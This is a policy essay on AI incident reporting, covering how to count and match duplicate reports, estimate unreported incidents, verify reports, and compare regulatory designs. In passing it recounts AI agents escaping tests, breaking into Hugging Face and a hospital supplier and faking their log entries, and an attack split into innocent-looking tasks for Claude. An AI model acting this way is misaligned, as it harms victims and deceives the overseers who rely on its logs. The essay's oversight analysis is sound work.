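The OECD has also designed a common form for governments. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and the organisation behind it are optional, and the form has no field for an incident number. Two governments could use the form correctly and still be unable to tell that they had received reports about the same event. The optional fields make sense for members of the public, who may not know which model they were dealing with. A developer usually does know, and the framework allows authorities to make more items mandatory.

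### What counts as one incident?

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they used accounts on four other services. This could count as one incident, five or 700. An emergency responder would probably count five, because each of the five services had its own systems to secure. An engineer studying the cause might count one, because one badly isolated test led to all of it.

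*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions of this problem. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. It isn't clear when the faulty component came into use, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. A translation program may make the same offensive mistake for thousands of users, and the database calls a repeat a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Some harms, such as the spread of misinformation by a recommendation system, may be visible only across a whole population.

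Several AI systems can also cause an incident together without any of them failing. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) give the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. They criticise the European Commission for assuming, in its draft guidelines on Article 73, that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They also point to a cyberattack in which a state-linked group divided the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own.

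The AI Incident Database's current rule for campaigns seems a good basis for official records. Editors may create one record for the whole campaign and further records for events within it that are worth finding separately and have, for example, their own victim, date or consequence. They link the records and don't create one for every post or target. Under this rule, the Hugging Face case would have one campaign record and up to five records for the affected services. Authorities could then publish both totals without anyone confusing them. A campaign record could also list several AI systems from different developers, which the petrol-station case would need.

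### Matching reports step by step

The simplest way to match two reports is for both to carry the same number. Software security has used such numbers since 1999 under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. For example, CVE-2021-44228 refers to the same flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, in every report that cites it. Several hundred organisations can issue numbers, each within its own area and under common rules. They can reserve a number before they publish any details.

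AI authorities could do the same without setting up a central office. In the hospital example, Germany's cybersecurity office would give the radiology company a number when the company files its first report on Day 2. When the hospital traces the break-in on Day 6, the radiology company could pass on the number, and the developer could quote it to the AI Office on Day 11. Companies and authorities can share the number even if the report is secret, because it reveals nothing about the incident.

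CVE numbers identify flaws, and attackers can use one flaw in thousands of incidents. An AI incident therefore needs its own number, with the CVE number optional. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach in a catalogue of incidents and security findings involving AI agents. Each record has a permanent number that is never reused.

Two authorities will still often give the same incident separate numbers before anyone notices the connection, so their forms need a few **core fields** in common. The most useful are probably the time of the event, the organisation affected, the AI system and its operator, and technical traces such as network addresses. Reporters must be able to answer "unknown", and software shouldn't count that answer as a mismatch. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that clocks in distributed systems can be inconsistent, so matching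 should also allow for some difference between reported times.

The next step is to find **candidate pairs**. Five hundred reports form 124,750 possible pairs, far too many for people to read, so software first discards those with nothing in common. It should compare event dates rather than report dates, because reporting delays averaged 170 days in the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied.

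Software can then score the remaining pairs using a method from census work. As an invented example, suppose two reports name the same affected company, which happens in 90% of true matches but only 1% of unrelated pairs. This agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 90. If the dates are also close, as they are in 80% of matches and 10% of other pairs, the odds rise by another factor of eight, for a total of 720. If only one pair in 1,000 is a true match to begin with, the chance that this pair is one rises to about 42%, which is too uncertain to act on. A shared network address, found in 50% of matches and 0.1% of other pairs, would raise it above 99%. Multiplying the factors this way assumes that the clues are independent.

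**Human reviewers** should decide whether two reports match when the answer isn't obvious. Kumar and colleagues had a curator check every link their matching rules proposed, and they merged 115 duplicates, which reduced 602 candidate records to 487. Atherton and McGregor likewise have editors review the database's list of similar names and warn them never to merge two names because of a similarity score alone. A wrong merge is usually worse than a missed match. If officials miss a match, two teams may do the same work. But if the agent broke into two radiology companies in the same week and officials merged the reports, the second victim could disappear from the record.

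A safe merge keeps every original report, with its sender, date and report number, and adds a joint record linking to them all. If one report puts the number of patient records at 500 and another at 2,000, the joint record should show both figures until someone resolves the difference. Any report number no longer in use should redirect to the one that remains. A log should show who approved the merge and why, so that a later official can undo it.

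A small team could match reports so that every authority doesn't have to read all of them. If the team saw only the core fields and stayed separate from enforcement staff, this would respect most of the use limits described earlier. But the team would need legal authority. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate them.

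### What duplicates reveal about missing reports

Duplicate reports can help authorities estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that authority A holds 60 incidents, authority B holds 40, and 24 appear on both lists. B therefore has 24 of A's 60 incidents, or 40%. If B hears about 40% of all incidents, its own 40 must come from a total of about 100:

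60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The authorities have seen 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 incidents between them, so about 24 of the estimated 100 are missing. Chance alone makes that total uncertain by roughly 20 in either direction. The method is almost useless with very small numbers. If A holds six incidents, B holds four and two match, the estimate is 12, but with only one match it would be 24.

The calculation assumes that an incident known to A is no more or less likely than any other to reach B. The table shows how the estimate changes when this assumption fails or something else goes wrong. The true total is 100 in every row.

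| Situation | A | B | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports reach A and B independently | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |
| Candid firms tend to tell both | 60 | 40 | 32 | 75 |
| Firms tend to choose one authority | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| Officials miss four real matches | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| A forwards everything to B | 60 | 76 | 60 | 76 |

Differences in candor between firms are probably the most serious problem when estimating the total number of AI incidents this way. A firm that reports an incident to one authority is likely to report it to the other, so the two lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Firms that report to neither authority have no effect on the estimate. If half of all incidents happened at such firms, an estimate of 100 would cover only the other half, and the true total would be 200.

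The opposite error occurs when firms report only to the friendliest regulator, or when the two laws cover different events. A privacy authority and a cybersecurity office might have few incidents in common only because one collects reports of leaks and the other collects reports of outages. The comparison should include only events that both laws cover.

Automatic sharing makes this check useless. If A forwards every report, B receives the 36 incidents it lacked and now holds 76, including all 60 of A's. The estimate is then 60 × 76 / 60 = 76, the number already seen, however many incidents remain hidden. Marking the forwarded reports wouldn't help, because a firm that knows its report will reach both authorities has no reason to file twice. I think this drawback of a single entry point is fairly small compared with its benefits.

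A separate list from victims could restore the check. Suppose victims report 30 incidents and 19 of them match the 76 in the shared system. The estimated total is 76 × 30 / 19 = 120. More usefully, officials now have 11 specific incidents to investigate that no firm reported.

Even this list isn't fully independent. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. If victims' disclosures prompt developers to come forward, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Victims also can't report an incident that never left the developer's own systems. Kumar and colleagues reject this use of duplicates for their own registry because its sources overlap and aren't random samples. They are right that the result wouldn't be a trustworthy count, but an authority could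 still use it as a warning, for example if the estimated number of missing incidents doubled in a year while the reporting rules stayed the same.

### Checking whether reports are complete and true

An estimate that 24 incidents are missing doesn't identify them or show whether the other 76 were reported accurately. Authorities have six main ways to check.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
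|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | What an agent did, step by step | Actions nobody recorded, and records the agent faked |
| Attribution of agents | Who was operating the agent | Why it acted as it did |
| Victims and outside researchers | Incidents the firm overlooked or hid | Incidents that stayed inside the firm |
| Whistleblowers | What staff knew, and deliberate concealment | Incidents no employee noticed |
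| Audits | Differences between a firm's records and its reports | Rare events, if the auditor checks only a sample |
| Penalties for false statements | Nothing directly, but lying becomes riskier | Facts that nobody asked about |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes between what a firm should report and what it should keep for investigators who ask. It calls for activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. To guard against later editing, a developer could send an authority a daily hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents. But it can't show that an entry was true when written, and the agents in the Hugging Face case had faked some of their log entries. Privacy also limits how long firms should keep logs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging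 users' data raises privacy concerns even if codes replace their names. Logs from internal tests, where several of the recent breakouts began, usually contain less personal data, so developers could keep them longer.

GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. An agent could carry a signed identifier, like a number plate, that only authorities could look up. But an escaped agent might drop the identifier or use a stolen account. As a backup, an authority could send all frontier developers the victim's network address and the time of the attack, and ask whether any of their agents had connected. This would be practical with only about eight developers to ask, but it wouldn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers of open-weight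 models have trouble observing incidents, and argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of firms that deploy AI.

*Victims and researchers.* Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers commit to watching media, research and incident databases and to opening channels for users and third parties, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But reports made through these channels go to the developer, which may have the most to hide. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no structured way for outsiders to report incidents in the draft Article 73 guidelines. Outsiders can be wrong, and the RubyGems dispute shows how hard it can be to interpret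 an agent's behaviour without its logs, so their reports should be treated as grounds for an inquiry rather than as proof.

An employee may be the only person who can tell an authority that managers knew about an incident and decided not to report it. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, and people at outside testing firms may be less sure whether they are protected. Fernández Ashman and colleagues say that the Commission was building a confidential whistleblowing tool with no clear link to the incident rules. Tips are also a poor basis for statistics, since how much employees reveal may depend on how unhappy they are at work.

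*Audits.* Random sampling works badly for rare events. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. An auditor who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three, and would have needed about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance. It would be better to search all the logs automatically for warning signs, such as unexpected internet connections, and then read the suspicious runs closely. The auditor should also compare the firm's internal incident tickets with the reports it filed. If engineers opened 50 tickets and the firm reported five, the auditor can ask about the other 45. Matias and Zhang add that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that reporting needs strong standards on conflicts of interest. An auditor that depends on the developer for future work has such a conflict.

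*False statements.* In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, even in a voluntary report. The threat of prosecution deters lying only if some other check might expose the lie. It can also make firms vaguer, because a vague report is harder to prove false. Specific questions help, and a form could ask whether anyone at the firm had noticed related activity earlier. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage reportedly didn't know how significant the events of May had been, so they might have answered "no" in good faith. The form should therefore require the firm to ask the teams involved before it answers, and to record whom it asked.

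## Which overall design best keeps reporting honest?

Governments could combine the tools described so far in many ways, but most combinations resemble one of four designs:

- Separate duties: every authority keeps its own form, deadline and penalty, as most do now.
- A sole regulator: one agency receives every report, investigates, and imposes the only penalty.
- A neutral hub: a body that can't penalise anyone receives every report and sends each authority the facts it needs. Authorities may not use the report as evidence or as a lead against the firm that filed it.
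- Two channels: reports of serious incidents go through a mandatory shared channel to every authority entitled to them, and firms that report get penalty credit. Near misses go to a confidential body, and a firm that reports one pays no penalty for it unless it acted deliberately.

The two-channel design seems the best of the four, mainly because it gives a firm a reason to report a near miss that nobody else has noticed. Its advantage is smaller for incidents that hurt people, and in some ways it is easier to cheat than the others.

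### The hospital example under each design

The dates for separate duties are the latest that current laws allow. The other designs assume that a firm must send a brief notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident. They also assume, unrealistically, that one law could bind both Germany and California.

| Design | Who learns what, and when | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | Germany's cybersecurity office hears of an unknown intruder by Day 2, the AI Office hears of a misbehaving model by Day 11, and the US health department hears of the copied records by Day 61 | Each authority alone, unless they notice the connection |
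| Sole regulator | The regulator hears of the intruder by Day 2 and of the model by Day 7; others learn what it tells them | The regulator, for both causes and fault |
| Neutral hub | The hub has both reports by Day 7 and sends each authority the facts it needs | A fact-finder for causes; regulators for fault, from their own evidence |
| Two channels | Every entitled authority has the facts from both reports by Day 7; the engineers' analysis stays confidential | A fact-finder for causes; a lead authority for fault |

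The sole regulator would probably act fastest, but it would decide what everyone else learns. An AI agency might not think to tell the health department about the 800 Californian patients. Engineers answering its questions about causes would also know that it sets the fine.

The hub has a partial precedent in the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe as taking reports of events such as environmental damage and railway accidents and passing them to the responsible agencies. The federal law on hazardous releases bars prosecutors from using such a report, or information obtained through it, in a criminal case against the person who made it, except to prosecute them for lying. The law still allows civil penalties, so a hub for AI would need a broader limit on how reports can be used.

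A broader limit could hurt the stroke patient if it also kept the report out of private lawsuits, as CIRCIA's does. Under the two-channel design, the patient's lawyers could obtain the factual file.

The two-channel design might even have prevented the injury. If the same agent had broken into another company's server a month earlier without causing harm, its developer could have reported this in confidence, and hospitals could have received a warning.

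### What the firm risks

The next table applies the earlier invented amounts to three incidents. Outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden serious incident. For the hospital disaster, the chance is 90% because the hospital group and the radiology company both know about it. For the harmless break-in, it is 5%, and no law requires a report, so the firm pays no surcharge for keeping quiet. Each cell shows the expected cost of reporting, then the expected cost of silence, in millions of dollars.

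| Design | Hidden serious incident | Hospital disaster | Harmless break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duties, with one discount | 26.5 or 18: stays silent | 26.5 or 54: reports | 26.5 or 1.5: stays silent |
| Sole regulator | 5.5 or 6: reports | 5.5 or 18: reports | 5.5 or 0.5: stays silent |
| Neutral hub | 9.5 or 18: reports | 27.5 or 54: reports | 2 or 1.5: stays silent |
| Two channels | 11.5 or 18: reports | 11.5 or 54: reports | 0.5 or 1.5: reports |

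The developer reports the hospital disaster under every design because it can't expect to hide it. Under separate duties, it doesn't report the hidden serious incident because the two penalty discounts are missing. Reducing penalties for firms that report would fix this without a shared channel. For serious incidents, coordinating penalties therefore matters more than merging channels.

The sole regulator does well partly because the firm faces only a third of the total penalty. If lawmakers tripled the fine and the surcharge to make up for this, the firm would still report, because reporting would cost it $15.5 million and staying silent would cost $18 million. But it would stop monitoring, because the larger fine would make incidents too expensive to find.

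Only the two-channel design gets the firm to report the harmless break-in, because it waives the penalty even if a regulator learns of the event in another way. That would change if each regulator would fine the firm only $1 million for a harmless break-in, because staying silent would then cost $150,000 on average, less than the $500,000 cost of reporting. Gailmard and colleagues suggest giving firms something in return for their reports, such as aggregated industry data, benchmarking or technical support.

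A duty to report near misses would also help. With the original fines and a surcharge for concealment, staying silent would cost the firm $3 million, so it would report the break-in to a neutral hub as well. It would still not report it under separate duties or to a sole regulator.

### Six ways to cheat

A firm or official trying to defeat these designs would use different tricks against each. The ratings are judgments about how exposed each design is to those tricks before anyone adds a rule to protect it.

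| Attempt | Separate duties | Sole regulator | Neutral hub | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial early report | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Deliberate ignorance | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Splitting an incident | Moderate | Low | Low | High |
| Delay | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Capture | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Broken promise | Low | Low | High | Moderate |

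On the day of a break-in, a firm might file one line about a network fault and later claim protection for everything that comes out. To prevent this, the rules should protect only the facts the firm discloses, and withdraw that protection if the firm left out something important that it knew. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a think-tank proposal, similarly combines liability protection with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that independent auditors could help detect misreporting. However, an honest firm can't be sure its first report will keep its protection, so it may wait or send far too much detail. Giving firms a period to correct their reports without penalty would reduce this problem but not remove it.

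Under separate duties, the firm in the earlier example saves $1 million a year by deliberately not monitoring. The other designs all make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring, but under the two-channel design the difference is only $0.3 million. A legal duty to monitor, with a penalty for neglecting it, would strengthen the incentive. The duty should include a complaints channel for users, since some developers don't have one. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% to a government agency. The drawback of a monitoring duty is that officials would have to define adequate monitoring for a technology that changes every few months, and a small clinic would find the standard harder to meet than a frontier developer would.

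A developer could split one incident into several, reporting the hospital break-in confidentially as a near miss and attributing the patient's injury to someone else's outage. To prevent this, the law should group events that share a cause before applying the reporting threshold. If any event in the group is serious, the whole group goes through the mandatory channel.

Firms exploit gaps in reporting thresholds. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then didn't report thefts in which the intruders had also taken the key. A study that Wei and Heim cite found 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches in states that closed this loophole. Grouping related events has drawbacks, however. Firms and officials will argue over which events belong together, and a firm might lose protection for an honestly reported near miss if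 a related event later hurt someone. The firm should keep its protection for the earlier report but not receive any for the later harm.

OpenAI waited a month in the Medicare case before telling Australia, on 10 September 2026, about a breach that had happened in June (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). To keep firms from waiting for their lawyers before they report, a reporting clock could start when any employee or contractor has facts that point to an incident. The first notice would need only a few facts and a contact, and honest mistakes in it would carry no penalty. Authorities would get more false alarms and would need staff to sort through them at night and at weekends.

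A hub can't fine anyone, but one captured by the industry can still protect it by delaying or understating warnings. Wei and Heim note that the FAA's voluntary programmes rest on a close relationship with airlines, and that a similar relationship in AI could raise concerns about capture. The hub should publish how many reports it received, how quickly it passed them on and how many of its warnings the recipients ignored. Victims and employees should also be able to report directly to another authority. Direct reporting brings back some of the duplication the hub was meant to remove, and with so few frontier developers, even the published totals may reveal who reported.

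If one regulator broke its promise and used a protected report to fine a firm, other firms might stop reporting to the hub. The limits on how regulators use reports should therefore be in a statute that firms can enforce in court, and the regulator should have to prove that its evidence came from somewhere else. Some careless firms would escape penalties because a regulator couldn't prove this. Foreign authorities, which the statute wouldn't bind, should get only a short alert, even though this might slow a legitimate investigation abroad.

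The two-channel design needs most of these rules, which is a serious drawback. A government that couldn't write or enforce them would do better to keep separate duties and coordinate the penalties.

### Where the published proposals agree and conflict

Most published proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (CSET, 2024), Dixon and Frase add a third channel for reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. They argue that each channel is inadequate on its own. In health care, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

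Dixon and Frase's "federated" framework is fairly centralised. One government body would set minimum requirements, and other agencies or private organisations would adapt them to their own fields. This framework could improve any of the four designs, including separate duties, because it standardises what firms report without specifying who receives the reports.

The proposals disagree most about which events to include. Gailmard and colleagues want to start with a narrow set of serious harms and widen it after regular reviews, as do Bommasani and colleagues in their report for California. Both worry that a broad reporting duty would bury important reports among trivial ones. The two works share several contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

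GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses now, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The events of 2026 support this position, because a narrow duty based on harm would not have covered most of the known breakouts. A law could make the broader duty precise by listing and defining a dozen kinds of near miss, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should have kept it offline.

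The two-channel design leaves near-miss reporting voluntary. Wei and Heim accept that it could be made mandatory, but write that researchers agree near-miss systems should not punish people for reporting themselves. A sensible compromise would be to require reports to the confidential body and penalise only hiding a near miss. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage candour, which seems right because so little is known about how they affect AI firms. It also proposes requiring developers to plan how to fix a failure, and having someone check that they fixed it.

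In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This could make reporting less honest. The exemption would reward testing, but incident reports are most useful for the failures that testing missed. A lighter reporting form would be a better reward.

Proposals also differ on where reports should arrive. Gailmard and colleagues favour a central intake that distributes reports to specialist agencies. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a hub that would allow confidentiality and let only government agencies see sensitive details about AI systems. This resembles the neutral hub, but keeping details from the public is much weaker protection than a ban on leads.

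Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests that information in Britain could eventually flow the other way, from existing regulators to a central government team. The team would start with the most urgent gaps, because the regulators are unlikely to capture new kinds of harm from frontier AI. Shaffer Shane would also have the government report failures in its own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits. This would be a good first test of a reporting form, since ministers can order departments to use it without first deciding how to handle company fines.

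Senator Ed Markey's bill, one of several relevant bills in Congress, would create a board that could subpoena witnesses and investigate both hacks by AI agents and near misses, without assigning fault. Johnson reports that the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. That limit guards against control by one party but not by the industry.

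In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The board would review hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it could probably investigate the hospital break-in but perhaps not the one at Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act would move the United States closer to a sole regulator. According to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, the bill combines federal incident reporting and independent audits with provisions overriding state law in three areas. If reporting to the states is one of them, the developer in the hospital example would file fewer forms, but California, New York and Illinois might no longer get information about the incident directly.

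### Could a mandate backfire?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a sweeping mandate could burden firms and produce little useful information. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he said disclosure mandates "sometimes … can backfire" and warned that reporting could lead to lawsuits. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

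Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk from lawsuits. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and it has records to prove this if it reported incidents, learned from other firms' reports and made improvements.

Each of them is right about a different kind of firm. A developer that reports an escape in May and fixes the cause in June has good evidence that it took care. If it reports the escape and does nothing, plaintiffs can use the report to prove that it knew of the problem. Lawyers who handle cyber breaches seem to expect the second case more often, since many of them advise against writing a final report. Jeanmarie's argument also needs a rule that a firm can use its own protected report in its defence only if it gives up the protection and lets the other side read the whole document.

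The two are closer on what to make mandatory than the exchange suggests. Jeanmarie's proposal is already fairly focused, requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction while leaving near-miss reports voluntary. The objection applies more strongly to GovAI's broader duty, although precise definitions would address part of it.

A fully voluntary system also has problems. After the recent breakouts, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by investigations. A mandate may also benefit careful firms. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, the public will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

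### Evidence, analogy and values

None of the studies behind these choices tested an AI reporting system. In the table, "evidence" means researchers measured something similar in another field, and "analogy" means an arrangement seems to work elsewhere but nobody has isolated its effect.

| Choice | Basis | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of serious incidents | Evidence | Identity-theft complaints fell after states required breach reports; manufacturers' mandatory reports supply about 90% of one major FDA database |
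| Precise thresholds | Evidence | Complaints fell when states closed the encryption loophole |
| Several routes for reports | Evidence | Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the FAA's reports of wildlife strikes and added detail to another 7% |
| A recipient that can't penalise | Analogy | Success in aviation, but much less in rail |
| One entry point | Analogy | Drug side effects and chemical spills |
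| Bans on leads, and penalty credit | Analogy and theory | Leniency for cartels; the invented figures above |
| An independent fact-finder | Analogy | Air accidents, and one voluntary inquiry at OpenAI |
| Victims' access to the facts | Values | Whether fairness to them outweighs some loss of candour |
| Federal law overriding state law | Mostly values | Who should hold power over AI firms |

The railway example suggests that few firms may join the confidential half of the two-channel design. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined the close-call scheme by 2022, even though NASA runs it as well as the aviation scheme, and some railroads left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. They also note that airline unions help run some of the FAA's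 programmes, and AI firms have almost no unions. These are good reasons to require near-miss reports instead of relying on firms to volunteer them.

Requiring people to report may also have limited effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and conclude that reporting works best when the people who report share the regulator's interest in reducing the risk or have an incentive such as a safe harbour.

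The hardest value judgment is how much prevention to give up for honest reporting. Suppose again that a safeguard would halve the 20% chance of a serious incident. It is worth $1.4 million to the firm under separate duties, $1.15 million under the two-channel design, $0.95 million with a neutral hub and $0.55 million with a sole regulator. If the safeguard costs $1.2 million, the firm buys it only under separate duties, but that is also the only design under which it hides the incident. A government might reasonably accept a few more data leaks to learn about all of them. For incidents that could kill thousands of people, it should require the safeguard by law, whatever reporting system it chooses.
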